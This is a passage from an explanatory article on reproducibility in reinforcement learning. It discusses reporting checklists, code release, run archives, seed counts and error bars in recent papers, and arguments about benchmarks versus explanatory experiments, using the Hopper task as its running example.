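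The checklist required neither a minimum number of runs nor a statistical test. The phrase "evaluation runs" was also ambiguous, since a researcher who trained one robot and tested it for 100 episodes could have answered "100".

More recent guidelines, which *SEAR* (2026) reproduces, remove this ambiguity. Authors have to name the source of variation their error bars represent, explain how they calculated them, and say whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. The guidelines also warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. They still set no minimum number of runs.

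In 2019, NeurIPS also began to expect, but not require, researchers to release the code for any new algorithm in an accepted paper by the time they submitted the final version. The policy exempted commercial simulators, so Hopper papers could comply even though MuJoCo still required a licence.

### What changed at NeurIPS

Fewer than half of the final papers at NeurIPS 2018 came with code, compared with 74.4 per cent in 2019. The policy probably contributed, but there was no comparison group, and code release was rising elsewhere too. At ICML, another large machine learning conference, the share of papers with code reached 67 per cent in 2019 after the organisers announced that they would consider code availability when selecting papers.

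Reviewers do not always look at the code released with a paper. At NeurIPS 2019, they reported 5,298 times that a submission included code, but only 2,255 times that they had looked at it. In 1,315 cases they found it useful for their review.

The answers to the checklist were not always convincing. Authors marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36 per cent of submissions, although only 9 per cent of submissions were mainly theoretical. About a third of reviewers found the checklist useful. Papers with more "yes" answers were often more likely to be accepted, but this may be because careful researchers write better papers. Pineau and colleagues acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved research quality.

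### Shared code

Stable-Baselines3 is a library of ready-made implementations of algorithms such as PPO, SAC and DQN. It saves researchers from writing their own baselines, which might contain bugs or lack important features. CleanRL puts each algorithm in a single file, so readers can find details such as observation normalisation without searching through a large library.

Neither library can prevent unequal tuning or a comparison with too few runs. Their defaults can also differ from those of other software. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows this for Atari games, where CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end an episode when the player loses a life, while Gymnasium and Google's Dopamine library continue until the game is over. Two researchers who keep the defaults may therefore be training on different tasks, much like researchers who use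 Hopper with and without early termination.

Sharing code can also spread mistakes. The error in Hopper's survival bonus remained in the standard environment until 2024, so everyone who used earlier versions with default settings trained with it. Pineau and colleagues therefore see value in rewriting an algorithm from its published description, even when the original code is available.

### An archive of complete runs

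Most papers publish only average learning curves, so other researchers have to repeat the baseline experiments to get the individual scores. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a public archive meant to avoid this duplication. It held nearly 25,000 runs, which had taken 72,000 hours in total. For each run, the archive stores the results throughout training, the hyperparameters, the random seed, the software versions, and the command that started it. A single command produces the instructions for repeating runs made with CleanRL.

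The archive also stores the algorithms' internal measurements, such as the KL divergence between PPO's successive policies. If PPO collapsed with a large network, as it did on Hopper in 2017, a reader could check whether the policy had been changing too quickly. Readers can also look at individual failures that disappear in an average.

Huang and colleagues used the archive to test a detail of PPO. The value function normally learns from a mixture of observed rewards and its own predictions, and they replaced this mixture with observed rewards alone. They trained the modified version three times on each of 15 tasks, including Hopper, and compared it with existing runs of the original Stable-Baselines3 code. The change lowered the combined score on Atari but made little difference on the physics-based tasks.

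Using archived runs roughly halved the training needed. But with only three new runs per task, this experiment could easily have missed a difference of several hundred points on Hopper.

An archive also has to keep up with software changes, since old runs on Hopper-v4, for example, are not an ideal baseline for new runs on Hopper-v5. Hardware can also affect results, even when software versions are recorded. In a second case study, one implementation of an Atari algorithm learned at noticeably different rates on different machines with the same hyperparameters. Huang and colleagues add that the libraries in the archive use different evaluation methods and names for the same measurements, which makes their runs harder to compare.

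### What surveys found

In *How much can change in a year?* (2023), Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues surveyed reporting practices in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several policies learn to work together. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75 per cent in 2021 to 63 per cent in 2022. A measure of spread appeared in 33.8 per cent of papers from 2016 to 2021 and in 31 per cent of those from April to December 2022.

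The later group contained only 29 papers, so the second change amounts to less than one paper. The counts show no sign of the improvement the new rules were supposed to bring, though they do not establish that reporting got worse. They cover only one branch of the field and stop before 2023.

### A sample of papers from 2026

A few recent papers, chosen for convenience, show the range of current practice but not how common each practice is. Three of them trained policies on Hopper. Jabs and colleagues used ten seeds on Brax's version and reported standard deviations. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging* averaged its PPO score over ten seeds. Li and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite algorithms, used three seeds on Hopper-v5.

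Li and colleagues give a mean and a standard deviation for each program before and after the search. The last column below is calculated from those figures, treating the runs as independent.

| Starting program | Score before | Score after | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own SAC | 2,475 ± 614 | 2,781 ± 862 | 306 | 748 |
| CleanRL's SAC | 2,361 ± 625 | 2,833 ± 520 | 472 | 575 |
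| Their own PPO | 1,920 ± 290 | 3,526 ± 58 | 1,606 | 209 |

Li and colleagues count all three gains as improvements, but the two for SAC are smaller than their standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The gain for PPO is nearly eight times its standard error, so it is much more convincing, even allowing for some luck in the choice of the winning program.

Li and colleagues' results on a robot-arm task show how a mean and standard deviation can mislead. One rewritten program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in its three runs. The paper's table lists 964.7 ± 1,359.5, a 141-fold improvement on the original program's average of 6.8. Yet two of the three runs scored below that original average, and the error bar would extend down to about −395, far below any of the scores. The paper does also give the three separate scores, as an example of how much the seed matters.

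Other reinforcement learning papers from 2026, mostly on different tasks, vary just as much:

- *ToolSearcher* (2026) gives no error bars and explains that they would have taken too much computation.
- *RL-IF* (2026) uses at least three seeds and reports standard errors.
- *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists the seeds for each experiment, between three and ten in most cases, and warns that runs with identical settings can diverge substantially.
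- Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, use seven seeds, 95 per cent confidence intervals and significance tests.
- *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses eight seeds but acknowledges that its intervals describe variation between episodes, not between seeds.
- *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds, shared between the algorithms, with bootstrap intervals.

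The last paper also calculates that 50 successes in 50 runs give a 95 per cent interval of 92.9 to 100 per cent for the true success rate. The same formula gives 44 to 100 per cent for three successes in three runs, so an algorithm whose robot hops well in all three might still fail about half the time.

Language model training has the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, given the spread it measured, detecting a two-percentage-point improvement takes about 99 seeds per version, and says that "almost nobody" runs that many.

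### The argument against relying on benchmarks

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that a rigorous comparison of algorithms often takes too much computation to be the main evidence for a new method. They ran each of eight algorithms on each of 14 small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, about 334,000 times, which gave almost exact averages. They then drew much smaller samples from the same runs and checked how often 95 per cent bootstrap intervals from those samples contained the true averages.

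They concluded that researchers should not trust such intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task, although the threshold is 50 in one of their figures when all tasks count equally. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more when the tasks are weighted to prevent an algorithm from winning merely because the weights suit it.

Agarwal and colleagues had found that about ten runs per game were enough for combined Atari scores. Jordan and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, and they used the ordinary mean instead of the interquartile mean. The two studies also used different tasks, so neither number applies directly to Hopper.

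Computing time is a weaker objection to the reporting rules on Hopper than on slower tasks. But even a precise ranking of algorithms on Gym Hopper may not hold on DMC Hopper, and it does not show why one algorithm did better.

### Experiments that explain a result

Jordan and colleagues want more scientific testing, by which they mean experiments that test how an algorithm works. Of the 144 reinforcement learning papers they examined from NeurIPS 2022, excluding mainly theoretical ones, 91 per cent compared algorithms on benchmarks and 35 per cent included a scientific test.

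In one of their examples, a policy had to find two goals in a grid of four rooms. They compared several exploration methods and measured how close each came to the best possible behaviour from every square, not only from the usual starting point. Starting episodes in rarely visited squares improved the policy across much more of the grid, which scores from the starting point alone would not have shown. They still ran each algorithm 100 times, and they acknowledge that scientific tests are not always easier to analyse statistically.

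*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows how a test of this kind can change the interpretation of a benchmark result. A neural network with memory beat one without memory by 25 percentage points at finding an object in a small grid world. Besides the obvious explanation, that the network remembered what it had seen, the gap could have come from its being about four times larger or from its using memory to count the steps left before the time limit.

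Reveron-Fonseca trained a network without memory, equal in size to the one with memory, and gave it the current time step as an input. The gap shrank to 3.3 points. Without the time step, the extra size had no measurable benefit. Most of the apparent advantage of memory therefore came from information about the time step.

The study used 188 runs and took about 30 hours on one laptop. Reveron-Fonseca wrote down the main comparisons in advance and used the final test maps only after settling the analysis. The statistical test uses every way of reversing the signs of the differences between paired runs. With three pairs there are only eight ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.25, however large the difference. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

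### The case for keeping standard tasks

Castro agrees that researchers should concentrate on understanding algorithms, but defends using old benchmarks for this purpose. Reviewers know the Atari games well, which helps them judge new results. Tasks that researchers invent to demonstrate a particular ability may favour their own method. Researchers can study why algorithms succeed or fail on a task even if the algorithms already score highly on it.

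Castro says a good benchmark should be well understood, diverse, easy to extend, and free of bias from the researchers who use it. Hopper's scoring and typical failures are well documented, and Hopper-v5 is easy to extend because users can change the robot and the reward. But Hopper is a single task, so it isn't diverse. Researchers also designed it to test control methods, which leaves room for bias, whereas professional designers made the Atari games for people to play.

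Castro also wants papers to explain how the mathematical problem an algorithm is meant to solve corresponds to the software. For Hopper, that explanation would cover the discount factor, which applies during training but not to the published return. Like Mania and colleagues, Castro recommends tuning on one set of tasks and evaluating on another.

Jordan and colleagues would also keep benchmarks, but only to check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment. A paper could then report that a new algorithm learned to hop in 17 of 20 runs and describe how the other three failed, without claiming that the algorithm is better than PPO or SAC.
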